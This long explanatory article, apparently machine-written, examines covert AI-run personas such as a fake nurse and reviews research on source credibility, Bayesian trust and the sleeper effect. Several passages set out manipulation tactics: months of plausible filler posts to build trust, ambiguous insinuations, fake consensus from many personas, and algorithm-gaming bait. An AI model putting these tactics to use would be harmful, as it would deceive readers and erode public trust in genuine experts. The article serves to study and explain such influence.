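# Synthetic trusted personas and large-scale AI persuasion

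## What a synthetic trusted persona is and how its influence can be measured

A synthetic trusted persona is an invented person, run largely or wholly by AI, whose operator hopes that people will believe its messages because of who it appears to be. Advertisers and propagandists have long invented spokespeople. Language models and image generators make this easier because they can supply the face, daily posts and replies that a human team once had to produce by hand. The persuasive effect of the invented identity is surprisingly hard to measure separately from that of the words.

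Suppose that some people use a language model to write posts for a social media account that appears to belong to a nurse called Anna, who doesn't exist. Before generating the first picture of her dog, they decide that Anna will eventually say she is skipping this year's vaccine, or that one of the candidates in the coming election would ruin her hospital. For eight months, the account posts about her night shifts and her dog. When the planned remark appears, several thousand people read it as coming from someone they know a little.

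At least one real account came fairly close. Emily Hart, a fictional blonde nurse from Buffalo, began posting on Instagram in January 2026, with pictures of ice fishing and beer, a video about a 12-hour hospital shift, and captions against abortion and for deporting immigrants. KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1* is an interview with her creator, a 22-year-old medical student in northern India who goes by "Sam". Google's Gemini model generated her pictures and proposed her name. Sam wanted money, and ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026) reports that he earned a few thousand dollars a month. He says the account had about 15,000 followers after roughly four weeks. A follower count doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind about deportation, though, and Sam recalls that the first people to write to Hart were men in their sixties and seventies who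 already supported Trump.

### Personas, bots, deepfakes and chatbots

A synthetic persona is an invented identity presented as a person, whose words, images or actions come largely or wholly from AI. It is covert if nobody tells the audience that it is AI, or who runs it. The definition says "largely" because people may do some of the work, as Sam did when he spent up to an hour a day on Hart's content. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on influence operations in Africa, predicts that campaigns combining human and AI work will be more common than fully autonomous ones, since an operation still needs people with local ties.

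Many fake accounts are not personas in any useful sense. In *Canada*, a typology of political bots, Dubois and McKelvey (2018) call bots that game digital systems to promote a message or channel "amplifiers". A rough test is to swap the account's profile for a different one. An amplifier works just as well with a new name and photo, because it promotes content through likes and reposts, but Anna would be less effective with a new name and no nursing career. One operator can combine the two approaches. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes "swarms" of AI agents that coordinate like a botnet while each agent keeps a persistent identity and a memory.

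In everyday use, a deepfake imitates a real person. The DISARM Foundation, which maintains a catalogue of techniques used in influence operations, files this under impersonation and has a separate entry, *Technique T0143.002*, for a fabricated persona, which someone presents without any legitimate claim to it. A fake video of a famous doctor exploits trust the doctor has already earned, and the doctor can publicly disown it. Anna has to build her own trust or draw on people's trust in nurses, and there is no real Anna to disown her. Some cases combine the two. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recalls accounts from 2024 that used photographs of real European influencers to portray keen Trump supporters who did not exist.

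The EU's AI Act draws the line elsewhere, defining a deepfake as image, audio or video content that resembles "existing" persons or things and falsely appears authentic. In its guidelines on the Act's transparency rules, the European Commission (2026) interprets "existing" to cover anyone who could plausibly exist, and expressly includes realistic AI-generated personas. Under this reading, a video of Anna would be a deepfake, but her written posts would not, because the definition leaves out text.

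An openly labelled virtual influencer is a synthetic persona but not a covert one. In practice, openness is a matter of degree. *Real Talk, Virtual Faces* (2026), an analysis of comments on such accounts, describes an audience that "knows, infers, or debates" that the figure is synthetic, so some followers may have read the label while others missed it. A chatbot that presents itself as a chatbot is even further from a covert persona. It may argue very well, but it claims no human life, so it is a useful comparison for measuring how much the words alone persuade.

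None of this depends on whether the persona's claims are true. In *Beyond Disinformation*, Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) propose examining four things separately: whether the content is careless about evidence, whether the actors are inauthentic, whether they coordinate, and whether all this is hidden. A fake nurse who posts only sound medical advice is still inauthentic. They don't count an anonymous dissident as inauthentic, because hiding a name is different from pretending to be someone else. They treat a hidden false identity alone as only "possibly" part of a deliberate campaign. If the account also coordinates with others, they raise this to "likely", and if its content is careless about evidence as well, to "definitely".

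### Three meanings of "identity"

When people say that a persona persuades through its identity, they could mean at least three things, and Emily Hart had some of each.

"Nurse" is a category label, like "human", "AI", "expert" or "layperson", that a persona can claim in one line of a profile. Such labels can affect source credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy an audience takes a speaker to be. Maldita.es (2026) found AI-generated doctors in over a third of 232 Facebook accounts giving health advice, and these personas depend heavily on such a label.

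She was also a Trump supporter talking to Trump supporters. This kind of trust comes from belonging to the same group as the audience, and a persona can signal membership without stating it, through slang, beer brands or a red cap. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* suggests that mimicking the voice of "someone like me" could add to influence in divided societies where people trust their relations more than institutions. The paper presents this as a plausible scenario and does not measure it.

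She also had a history, so people who had watched her for weeks knew her a little, or felt they did. Communication researchers call this kind of lasting, one-sided bond a parasocial relationship. The Conversation's *Why bad health information can seem so convincing* (2026) contrasts influencers, who gain credibility by appearing familiar and sincere, with AI doctors, who gain it by looking qualified.

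Evidence about one of these does not automatically carry over to the others. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had a chatbot argue for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. For some participants the chatbot identified itself as a human and for others as an AI. The difference in persuasion was 0.00 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033, so a label effect of more than about 0.07 points in either direction is unlikely. That is a fairly tight result. But it concerns one label, on a stranger, in one short conversation, and it would be a mistake to conclude from it that a year of following Anna counts for nothing. (Chen and colleagues themselves expect chatbots to grow more persuasive as users come to trust them and form parasocial relationships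 with them.)

The label given to a model can affect how much it persuades people. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants all talked to the same model but were told that it was a human expert, ChatGPT or a layperson. Participants' beliefs changed more when they thought the partner was a human expert, but not when they thought it was ChatGPT.

There will probably be more evidence on labels and shared groups than on long-term affection, because experimenters can easily assign the first two at random. To test the effect of eight months of affection for a nurse persona, they would have to spend eight months building it in a randomly chosen half of the participants.

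### Units

Most persuasion experiments compare people who received a message with a control group who did not. The effect is easiest to read as a percentage-point shift, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores on a 0 to 100 attitude scale. If the control group averages 50 and the group that read Anna's post averages 54, the shift is 4 points.

Some researchers instead report the share of people who end up on one side, also in percentage points. Chen and colleagues give both kinds of figure for one experiment. Their chatbot moved people an average of 0.363 points on the five-point scale across three questions. The scale spans four points from bottom to top, so this equals about 9 points out of 100. On one of those questions, the share who supported the lower fees rose by about 13 percentage points. The two figures measure different things, so comparing the 13 with another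 team's average shift of 9 would suggest a difference in persuasive power that may not exist.

To compare shifts in opinion measured on different scales, researchers divide them by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have an SD of 25, a 5-point shift is 0.2 SD. The SD depends on the sample, so the same shift can be larger in SD terms in one group than in another. Among people who mostly agree with one another, with an SD of 15, the same 5-point shift is 0.33 SD.

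### Separating the speaker from the argument

The cleanest way to separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the argument is to vary both in the same experiment. Researchers pair a weak or strong version of an argument with a speaker whom people trust either a little or a lot, and randomly assign each participant to one of the four combinations. The numbers below are invented and show the shift in percentage points against a control group.

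| | Low-trust speaker | High-trust speaker |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak argument** | 1 | 3 |
| **Strong argument** | 5 | 11 |

The source effect is the change in persuasion when a different speaker gives the same message. Reading along the rows, it is 3 − 1 = 2 points for the weak argument and 11 − 5 = 6 for the strong one. The message effect is the change when the same speaker gives a different message. Reading down the columns, it is 4 points for the low-trust speaker and 8 for the high-trust one. The interaction is the difference between the two source effects, 6 − 2 = 4, which equals the difference between the two message effects. In this made-up case, trust and argument reinforce each other. The interaction could also be negative, for instance if people rely on the speaker mainly when the argument gives them little information. Dual-process theories of persuasion try to predict, among other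 things, when people do this.

The share of persuasion due to the speaker's identity depends on the order in which the changes are counted. Going from the worst cell to the best adds 10 points. If trust is raised first, while the argument is still weak, it contributes 2 of the 10 points, or 20 percent. If the argument is improved first, trust contributes 6 points, or 60 percent. Nothing in the data favours one order over the other. Averaging them gives 40 percent, but that is a bookkeeping convention, and an operator with only weak arguments would still get just 2 points from the trusted speaker. The share has a single value only if the interaction between trust and argument strength is zero. If the bottom right cell had been 7, trust would have added 2 points in either row, and its share would have been 2 out of 6 in either order.

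The comparison of source and message effects also depends on how much the experimenter varied each one. Every message has a source, so an experiment can only compare one speaker with another. The source effect will look much larger if the low-trust speaker is a convicted fraudster rather than an anonymous account. Similarly, content will seem to be all that matters if a careful argument is compared with gibberish. A finding that content matters more than the speaker therefore applies only to the differences in content and speaker that the experiment tested.

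Interactions also take more participants to measure precisely than average effects do. With 4,000 participants split evenly over the four cells and an SD of 25, the margin of error is about ±1.5 points for the average source effect and about ±3.1 points for the interaction. Halving the interaction's margin takes four times as many participants. Even quite a large study can therefore provide little evidence about whether trust and argument reinforce each other.

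A harder problem is that the design requires the text to stay the same while the speaker changes, but what a real persona can credibly say depends on who it is. Anna can write "I saw this on my ward last night," but an anonymous account can't, or not with the same force. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the human alternative to the chatbot was a video of a teacher who explained that he had known gifted undocumented students who could not afford college. His firsthand experience seems to be part of both the source and the message. An experimenter who removes such lines to keep the wording constant can isolate the effect of the source, but that effect is probably smaller than the effect of a persona free to write its own material.

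### Being seen and being believed

Everything so far assumes that people read the message, which they do in experiments because they are paid to. Chen and colleagues draw on the political scientist John Zaller's point that a person must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. To see how much receiving the message matters, they ran advertisements on Meta's platforms offering people a dollar to talk to their chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, fewer than 1 in 100 had a conversation in which they made at least two statements.

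*IO Factory* (2026), a simulation of influence campaigns, sets the same condition. A post can count as influence only after a simulated civilian has seen and evaluated it, and a rule for updating that civilian's views has been met. Exposure was badly skewed in a well-known real campaign, the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016. Schroeder and colleagues recount that one percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and that there was no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

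A persona can therefore have a large influence by reaching more readers, even if it makes no single argument more persuasive. Suppose Anna and a faceless account post the same sentence about the vaccine, and it moves each reader by 2 points whoever posts it. A two-by-two experiment would correctly show a source effect of zero. But if 300 people read the faceless account's post and 15,000 read Anna's, hers has fifty times the total effect.

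A persona's viewers may not be the people it is meant to persuade, or they may not be paying attention to its message. Sam spliced a split-second picture of Hart in a swimsuit into some of her videos so that viewers would replay them and Instagram would treat the replays as a sign of quality. Views rose from a few hundred to between 10,000 and 50,000, but it is not known how many of those viewers read the caption. He also tried a liberal counterpart with dyed red hair and a nose ring, but she failed because people recognised her as AI and mostly ignored her. To capture the effect of both the viewers a persona attracts and those it puts off, a researcher would have to randomise who comes across an account and then measure the opinions of everyone assigned to it, including the people who scrolled past.

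## Theories of why the speaker matters

Someone scrolling through a feed might spend two seconds on Anna's vaccine post, long enough to notice that a nurse wrote it but not to think through what she wrote. Around 1980, psychologists developed two theories to predict when people will rely on the speaker and when they will rely on the argument. A later approach treats the speaker as evidence and uses probability theory to calculate how much her word should count.

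### When identity works as a shortcut

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, assume that people want their attitudes to be correct but can't examine every message they meet. They define "elaboration" as thinking about the arguments in a message and relating them to what one already knows. How much people elaborate depends on their motivation, which is higher when the topic affects them, and on their ability, which includes knowledge and freedom from distraction. When both are high, people take the "central route" and are persuaded by the merits of the arguments. When either is low, they take the "peripheral route" and rely on a cue such as the speaker's expertise or looks. The two routes are ends of a continuum, so the speaker's identity should lose influence gradually as people think harder.

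*Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) explains that identity can be more than a cue in the model, and that its role depends on how much the audience is thinking. Someone who is barely thinking may agree with Anna simply because she is a nurse. Someone unsure whether the post is worth their time may read it more closely because a nurse wrote it. For someone thinking hard, the identity can be an argument, as when a woman with good skin advertises a face cream.

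Closer reading hurts an operator whose arguments are weak. In a 1983 experiment that Kruglanski and Thompson describe, people examined arguments more carefully when a socially attractive person made them. Attractiveness increased agreement if the arguments were strong and reduced it if they were weak. If Anna's followers respond the same way, a weak argument about the vaccine would persuade them less coming from her than from a stranger.

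*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) drew a similar distinction between systematic processing, which is careful thought about all the available information, and heuristic processing, which applies a learned rule of thumb to an easily noticed cue. It reported an experiment in which the speaker's likeability swayed only participants with little at stake. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) lists rules such as "experts know best", "my own group can be trusted" and "consensus implies correctness". A persona can appeal to all three at once with a uniform, a red cap and a crowd of approving replies.

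The heuristic-systematic model also has a stopping rule. People want a certain level of confidence in a judgement, known as the sufficiency threshold. They try simple rules of thumb first, and think systematically only if those don't make them confident enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "a nurse said so" makes a reader 60 percent confident. That is enough to like a post, so the reader stops there. A parent deciding whether to vaccinate a baby might want to be 95 percent confident, and so has to start reading.

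People don't always want accuracy, though. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a "defence" motive, which leads someone to invoke "experts know best" when the expert supports their values and "outsiders can't be trusted" when the expert doesn't. The first men who wrote to Emily Hart already supported Trump, and a nurse who agreed with them may mostly have given them a reason to keep their beliefs.

### When identity changes how people read the argument

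The speaker's identity can influence even careful readers. Chaiken and Maheswaran showed this in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994), an experiment about an invented answering machine, the XT-100. Participants read a favourable description of the machine with strong, weak or ambiguous arguments. The experimenters told some that the description came from Consumer Reports, a magazine that tests products, and others that it came from a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. They also told half the participants that their opinion would count heavily and the other half that it would hardly matter.

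Participants who thought their opinion hardly mattered relied on the source and ignored the quality of the arguments. Among those who thought it counted, the source's effect depended on the arguments. When a credible source made weak arguments, or a dubious source made strong ones, only the arguments affected attitudes. When source and arguments pointed the same way, each had its own effect. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source influenced what participants thought about the machine as they carefully weighed the description, and those thoughts then affected their attitudes.

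Ambiguous messages seem the most useful to someone running a persona. Anna, a fake nurse, can write that she has seen some things on her ward lately and is waiting a while before getting her vaccine, without claiming that it is dangerous. A conscientious follower will wonder what a nurse might have seen, and will probably imagine something worse than anything Anna could have got away with writing.

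Arguments can also change how people see the speaker. *On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion* proposes that people sometimes judge a speaker's expertise from the quality of the arguments and then rely on that judgment to form an opinion. In one study it reports, perceived expertise accounted for part of the effect of argument quality. This makes source and message effects harder to separate, because a stranger who argues well may come to seem like an expert during the argument, and an experimenter would count all of the resulting persuasion as a message effect.

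### A feed and a long conversation

The two models make much the same prediction about a feed. People scrolling through it have little motivation or time to think, so the fact that a speaker is a nurse should matter a good deal compared with the quality of her reasoning. Petty and Cacioppo add that attitudes formed this way fade quickly, resist counterarguments poorly and predict behaviour less well, so a persuader has to keep reminding people of the cue. They allow that enough repetition might produce lasting attitudes even without much thought. Repetition used to require paying for advertising slots or posters, but an AI-run account can post every day at almost no cost.

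A long conversation should give arguments more influence relative to the speaker's identity, at least for someone who cares about the topic and can follow it. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that the nurse label will then add little and that any change of mind will last longer. In the heuristic-systematic model, the label can still add to arguments that support the same conclusion and affect how listeners interpret ambiguous ones. The models differ less than this suggests. Chaiken and Ledgerwood say the elaboration likelihood model treats its two routes as mutually exclusive, but Kruglanski and Thompson quote its defenders as expecting some overlap at most points on the elaboration continuum. Both models predict that identity will hardly matter when a motivated, capable listener hears clear arguments that contradict what the speaker's identity would suggest.

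A long conversation with a chatbot doesn't guarantee careful thought, because the chatbot can make more factual claims in ten minutes than anyone could check in a day. Petty and Cacioppo expect people who are motivated but unable to evaluate a message to rely on cues, such as the number of arguments. So if a chatbot is more persuasive when it makes more factual claims, people may be weighing the claims or just responding to how many there are.

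Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations with a language model about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. Participants' convictions were fairly stable. Those who reported more change of opinion tended to trust language models more, which suggests that people's views of the source still matter after ten turns of argument. They also tended to score higher on "need for cognition", the enjoyment of effortful thinking, which would make sense if the arguments were partly responsible for the change. The study is weak evidence about causes because participants rated their own change of opinion and there was no comparison group that didn't talk to a model.

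### The speaker as evidence

Kruglanski and Thompson reject the two routes. In their "unimodel," a speaker's expertise and a message's arguments are both evidence from which people draw conclusions. "She is a nurse, and nurses know about vaccines" has the same form as "the trial found no side effects, and trials detect side effects." Source and message still differ, but on their account people use the same kind of thinking to evaluate both.

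Bayesian models of testimony formalize how a speaker's reliability should affect what listeners believe. In *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015) argue that a rational listener should always consider a source's reliability, since ignoring it leads to badly calibrated beliefs. Relying on the speaker is therefore reasonable, and it is often the best option for people who cannot test a claim themselves.

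The rule for updating a belief after hearing a report is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the report

The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing a claim asserted if it is true, divided by the probability of hearing it asserted if it is false. Suppose a reader gives a claim about a vaccine a 30 percent chance of being true, or odds of 3 to 7. A genuine nurse would assert it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 9, so hearing the nurse assert the claim raises the reader's odds to 27 to 7, or about 79 percent.

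Now let a share *f* of apparent nurses be fakes who make the claim whether or not it is true. The likelihood ratio becomes:

(0.9(1 − *f*) + *f*) / (0.1(1 − *f*) + *f*)

| Share of fakes | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 79% |
| 5% | 6.2 | 73% |
| 20% | 3.3 | 58% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 43% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 30% |

A fairly small share of fakes makes a nurse's word much weaker evidence, because real nurses rarely make a false claim and fakes make it every time. If 20 percent of the nurses are fake, the probability of hearing the claim if it is true barely changes, from 0.9 to 0.92, but the probability of hearing it if it is false nearly triples, from 0.1 to 0.28.

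If a fifth of apparent nurses are fakes and the reader doesn't know it, Anna moves them to 79 percent when the evidence supports only 58. The reader is over-persuaded, and their only error is being wrong about *f*. A reader who knows about the fakes stops at 58 percent, but does so for every apparent nurse they can't verify, so a real nurse with a real warning loses the same 21 points.

This loss can occur even when fakes are rare, if readers believe they are common. If 5 percent of apparent nurses are fake but a reader thinks half of them are, a real nurse's warning leaves that reader 43 percent confident in it instead of 73. Any warning about fakes that works by making people more suspicious of nurses in general could have this side effect.

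Some indirect evidence suggests that suspicion spreads in this way. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) describes earlier research in which readers distrusted online profiles they suspected were AI-written, but only when AI-written and human-written ones appeared side by side. Suspicion may also fall on the wrong people. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), participants identified accurate AI-generated health text as AI 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 48.5 percent for pseudoscientific text. One suggested reason is that precise language sounds more like a machine than chatty pseudoscience does. If readers judge human writing the same way, a careful nurse would lose more trust than a careless one. Neither finding shows how much less persuasive real nurses have become, so for now the loss is mainly a prediction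 of the model.

The Bayesian account also makes a different prediction about long conversations. It predicts that the speaker's identity will keep mattering, however long the listener thinks, if the listener can't check the argument independently. A listener who can follow a mathematical proof doesn't need to trust the person presenting it, but "I saw this on my ward last night" depends on the speaker being a nurse who works on a ward. Most posts in a feed are assertions with no supporting argument, so the speaker's identity may be nearly all the evidence a reader has.

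### How a message changes trust in the speaker

A surprising claim should make the listener doubt the speaker. In the example with 20 percent fakes, the reader expects every fake to make the vaccine claim but only 34 percent of genuine nurses to do so. The claim should therefore raise the reader's estimate of the chance that Anna is a fake from 20 to 42 percent. If the reader had initially thought the claim 80 percent likely to be true, the estimate would have risen only to 25 percent.

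Collins and colleagues tested whether people revise their trust in a speaker based on what the speaker says. They asked 131 participants to rate speakers' reliability from 0 to 10, before and after imagining them make a claim. One speaker, a clinical nurse specialist called Michael, recommended either hot and cold liquids or, less plausibly, Valium for a severe cough. Expected claims raised reliability ratings by 0.45 points on average and unexpected ones lowered them by 1.14.

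In a companion experiment, 91 participants rated how convincing the claims were. A reliable speaker raised the rating by 1.9 points, while an unreliable one, such as a drug addict, lowered it by 0.72. So participants treated a bad source as evidence against the claim. An operator could exploit this by inventing an obnoxious persona to support the position they want to discredit. However, the speakers in the experiment were imaginary people described in one line, and the reported comparison of speakers pools plausible and implausible claims.

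The same paper describes a simple model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, in which a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect flips a coin. The model may explain Anna's eight months of posts about night shifts. Suppose a new follower thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she is reliable, then reads five unrelated statements that each already seemed 90 percent likely. Each statement multiplies the odds that she is reliable by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so after five the follower is 95 percent sure that she is. If she then makes the vaccine claim, the follower's belief in it rises from 30 to 94 percent. If it had been her first post, belief would have risen only to 56 percent. The surprising claim lowers her perceived reliability by about 3 points, which presumably does her little harm.

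Trust grows in this model, even though the follower has checked nothing, on the assumption that an unreliable source would have said something implausible by now. That assumption fails badly for a planned deception. Anna's operator chose the five statements because they were plausible. A follower who realised that a fake would post the same things should learn nothing from them, and their trust should stay at 50 percent.

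### Epistemic vigilance and cheap identities

People may be better protected than this suggests. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Some check whether a message fits with what the listener already believes. Others check whether the speaker is competent (knows the truth) and benevolent (intends to share it). They compare this to walking down a busy street, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but still pay some attention to where everyone is going.

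One objection comes from experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, which seemed to show that people believe first and examine later. Participants who were distracted while learning that a statement about a Hopi word was false tended to remember it as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care about these words. When other researchers used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared. The finding that three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been accurate before also gives Sperber and colleagues some support.

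*Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013), a later reply to a critic, goes further and attributes much of people's honesty to the vigilance of their listeners. Vigilance has this effect if a liar has something to lose. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that a confident human speaker risks their reputation and faces consequences over time for being wrong, whereas AI can produce the same signs of confidence without that risk. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) likewise includes a consistent persona among the proofs of identity that used to take effort and are now easy to produce. A real nurse caught lying about patients could lose her career, whereas the operator of an exposed persona like Anna loses some generated pictures and can start again the next week under another name.

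*How online misinformation works* (2025) points out that body language and other non-verbal cues do little to help people detect deception, and attributes the difficulty to the volume of content and sources that people have to monitor. The internet has therefore not taken away a reliable ability to spot liars. Sperber and colleagues agree that detecting lies from behaviour is hard, even for trained people. They also report that people judge a face's trustworthiness after a tenth of a second much as they do with unlimited time, so someone with an image generator could exploit these quick judgments. Vigilance requires a record of who said what and some consequence for those who were wrong. Medical licensing and similar institutions provide both, but readers benefit only if they look Anna up.

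*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* argues, more radically, that whether a text is attributed to AI or to a human appears not to affect people's vulnerability, and recommends teaching them to evaluate content. That may be good advice for an anonymous health article, but it doesn't help much with a claim about what happened on Anna's ward, because readers can only evaluate that claim by asking whether she really works on one.

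Using many personas makes the problem worse. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* warns that groups of them could create the appearance of a local consensus. Agreement is strong evidence only if people reached their views independently, and Sperber and colleagues suspect that people notice a lack of independence in a room but overlook it across a whole population. In the example without fakes, a second, independent nurse making the same claim would multiply the odds by another 9 and raise belief from 79 to 97 percent. If the same operator runs both Anna and Beth and would have posted the claim whether or not it was true, belief should have stayed at 30 percent.

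## Experiments that keep the message fixed and change the human source

Psychologists began measuring source effects around 1950 by printing the same article under different names. Most later experiments use this design, which is good for isolating what a name or one-line description adds to a text.

### Oppenheimer and Pravda

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students at Yale a booklet of four short articles. One was about whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, and the others were about antihistamines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Each ended with the name of its supposed author or publisher. Some students saw the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, while others saw the same text attributed to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Each topic had two versions, one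 for each side of the question, and each booklet had two trusted sources and two distrusted ones.

The students had rated the sources five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated opinion survey. About 94 percent called Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1 percent said the same of Pravda. Sixty-one students attended all three sessions, for a total of 244 article readings, 122 for each kind of source.

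Students moved towards an article's conclusion in a net 23.0 percent of readings when it was attributed to a trusted source, compared with 6.6 percent when the source was distrusted (the net figure is the percentage who moved towards the conclusion minus the percentage who moved away). They learned about as many facts either way, answering 84 and 82 percent of quiz questions correctly, so they had evidently read the articles from distrusted sources such as Pravda but were persuaded by them less often.

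Results varied widely by topic. An article attributed to Oppenheimer persuaded a net 36 percent of its readers, while the same article attributed to Pravda persuaded a net zero percent. On the future of cinemas, a film-gossip columnist whom few students trusted persuaded a slightly larger share of readers than Fortune magazine did (16.7 percent versus 12.9). With about thirty readers per source, this difference could easily be chance, though students may also have considered a gossip columnist a reasonable authority on films.

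Some of the sources were invented. Hovland and Weiss don't say which, but the "New England Journal of Biology and Medicine" looks like one, since the well-known journal is the New England Journal of Medicine. If so, 95 percent of the students trusted a journal that did not exist, presumably because its name resembled a real journal's. A fake nurse similarly relies on people's trust in real nurses.

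No participants read the articles without a named source, so the gap of 16 points could come from trust in Oppenheimer or from distrust of Pravda. Hovland and Weiss leaned towards the second explanation. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), a meta-analysis of many experiments, gives them some support, because it found that messages from credible sources were no more persuasive than messages with no named source. Kumkale and Albarracín presume that participants took the unnamed sources to be credible, which seems right for a text that a researcher hands out in a classroom. People probably trust an anonymous Instagram account less, so a nurse's uniform could add more to a message's persuasiveness there than in a classroom.

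### What remained after four weeks

The Yale students answered the same questions again four weeks later. Net movement towards the trusted sources had fallen from 23.0 to about 12 percent. For the distrusted sources it had risen from 6.6 to 14 percent, so the source effect had disappeared.

This delayed rise is called the sleeper effect, a term Hovland and two colleagues had coined after a wartime study in which an army film appeared to shift soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. They first suspected that people remember a message and forget who sent it. But more than half of the Yale students could still name the sources after four weeks. Hovland and Weiss therefore suggested that the students had stopped associating the content with its source. A student might still be able to name Pravda as the author but no longer think of Pravda when somebody mentioned submarines.

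The gap in agreement between trusted and distrusted sources can close in two ways, and researchers disagreed for decades about which one happens. In a relative sleeper effect, agreement with the trusted source fades, while agreement with the distrusted source fades less or changes only as much as everyone else's opinions. In an absolute sleeper effect, people who distrusted the source come to agree with it more over time, and their agreement increases more than that of people who never saw the message.

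Kumkale and Albarracín pooled 72 data sets and found a relative sleeper effect but, on average, no absolute one. Agreement with trusted sources fell by about 0.2 SD between the first and second measurements. Agreement rose by 0.08 SD among people given a reason to distrust the message, but opinions moved by the same amount in control groups that saw no message.

An absolute effect did appear when people had the motivation or ability to think about the message and learned only afterwards why they should distrust it. Their agreement later grew by about 0.25 SD, presumably because they had worked through the arguments before they had any reason to dismiss them. The growth was clearer when the reason for distrust was a note declaring the message false (0.22 SD) than when it was an untrustworthy source (0.02 SD). However, those notes always came after the message, so it is hard to separate the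 effect of the kind of warning from the effect of its timing.

Exposing a persona may therefore not end its influence. A follower who had thought hard about Anna's case against the vaccine, and then learned that she was generated, might drift back towards her conclusion once they stopped thinking about her. This requires an argument that doesn't depend on her being real, which a claim like "I saw this on my ward last night" doesn't provide.

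Reminding people who spoke can restore a trusted speaker's advantage after it has faded. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, tabulate the results of a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland in which the gap between a trusted and a distrusted speaker was at first 0.35 SD. Three weeks later, it was 0.75 SD among participants who were reminded who had spoken and 0.02 SD among those who were not. A social media account's name and face appear beside every post, so its followers are reminded of the source each time. The fading at Yale may therefore understate how long an identity keeps influencing people who continue to follow it.

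### A likeable man with one argument

The Yale experiment held the arguments constant, so it could not compare their influence with the speaker's. Chaiken's 1980 experiments varied both. In the first, 183 students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview with a university administrator, who called undergraduates either responsible and mature or irresponsible and immature. He then gave two or six arguments, either for sleeping much less than eight hours a night or for a change in the university's terms. Students in the high-involvement groups expected to discuss that topic at a later session, while the others expected to discuss something else.

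The table shows how far each group moved towards the administrator's position on a 15-point scale.

| | Likeable, six arguments | Likeable, two arguments | Unlikeable, six arguments | Unlikeable, two arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High involvement** | 2.79 | 2.20 | 3.28 | 0.48 |
| **Low involvement** | 3.16 | 1.98 | 1.41 | 0.95 |

Among students with little at stake, the likeable man shifted opinions about 1.4 points more than the unlikeable one, and hearing six arguments instead of two made no significant difference. Among those who expected to discuss the topic, six arguments shifted opinions about 1.7 points more than two, and likeability made no significant difference.

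This is what dual-process theory predicts, but the results don't establish that involvement changed the effect of likeability or of the number of arguments. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in the other don't show that the groups differ. That would take a significant interaction between involvement and likeability, or between involvement and the number of arguments. The p-values for these interactions were 0.25 and 0.24, meaning that differences at least this large would turn up about a quarter of the time if involvement made no difference. Students also rated the likeable administrator as more expert and trustworthy, so the manipulation did not isolate likeability.

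The second experiment gave 80 students in Toronto either one argument from a likeable administrator or five from an unlikeable one. Students were told that the proposed change of terms would take effect either in 1981, when it might affect them, or in 1985. Among those told 1985, opinions moved 4.68 points for the likeable administrator with one argument and 2.18 for the unlikeable one with five. Among those told 1981, the unlikeable administrator did better, with 3.73 points to 2.78, but that difference could be due to chance. This time the interaction was statistically significant. But the speaker and the number of arguments changed together, so the result can't show how much each contributed.

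Persuasion that depended on liking also faded faster. About ten days after the first experiment, a researcher telephoned the students, pretending to conduct a campus opinion survey. Among those who had read the likeable man's interview, persuasion had fallen from 2.59 points to 1.65 in the uninvolved group but held steady in the involved group.

### How large the effect is on average, and for whom

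Kumkale and colleagues pooled 53 data sets, with 4,502 participants, from experiments that attributed a message to a credible source for some people and a non-credible source for others, and that measured attitudes at least twice. Immediately after the message, the credible source was more persuasive by 0.42 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0.34 to 0.51). At the later measurement, about two weeks later on average, the difference was 0.23 SD. On a 0 to 100 scale with an SD of 25, these effects would be about 10 and 6 points.

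The same result can be expressed as the share of all the variation in people's answers that the source accounts for. With two groups of equal size and an effect of *d* standard deviations, the formula is:

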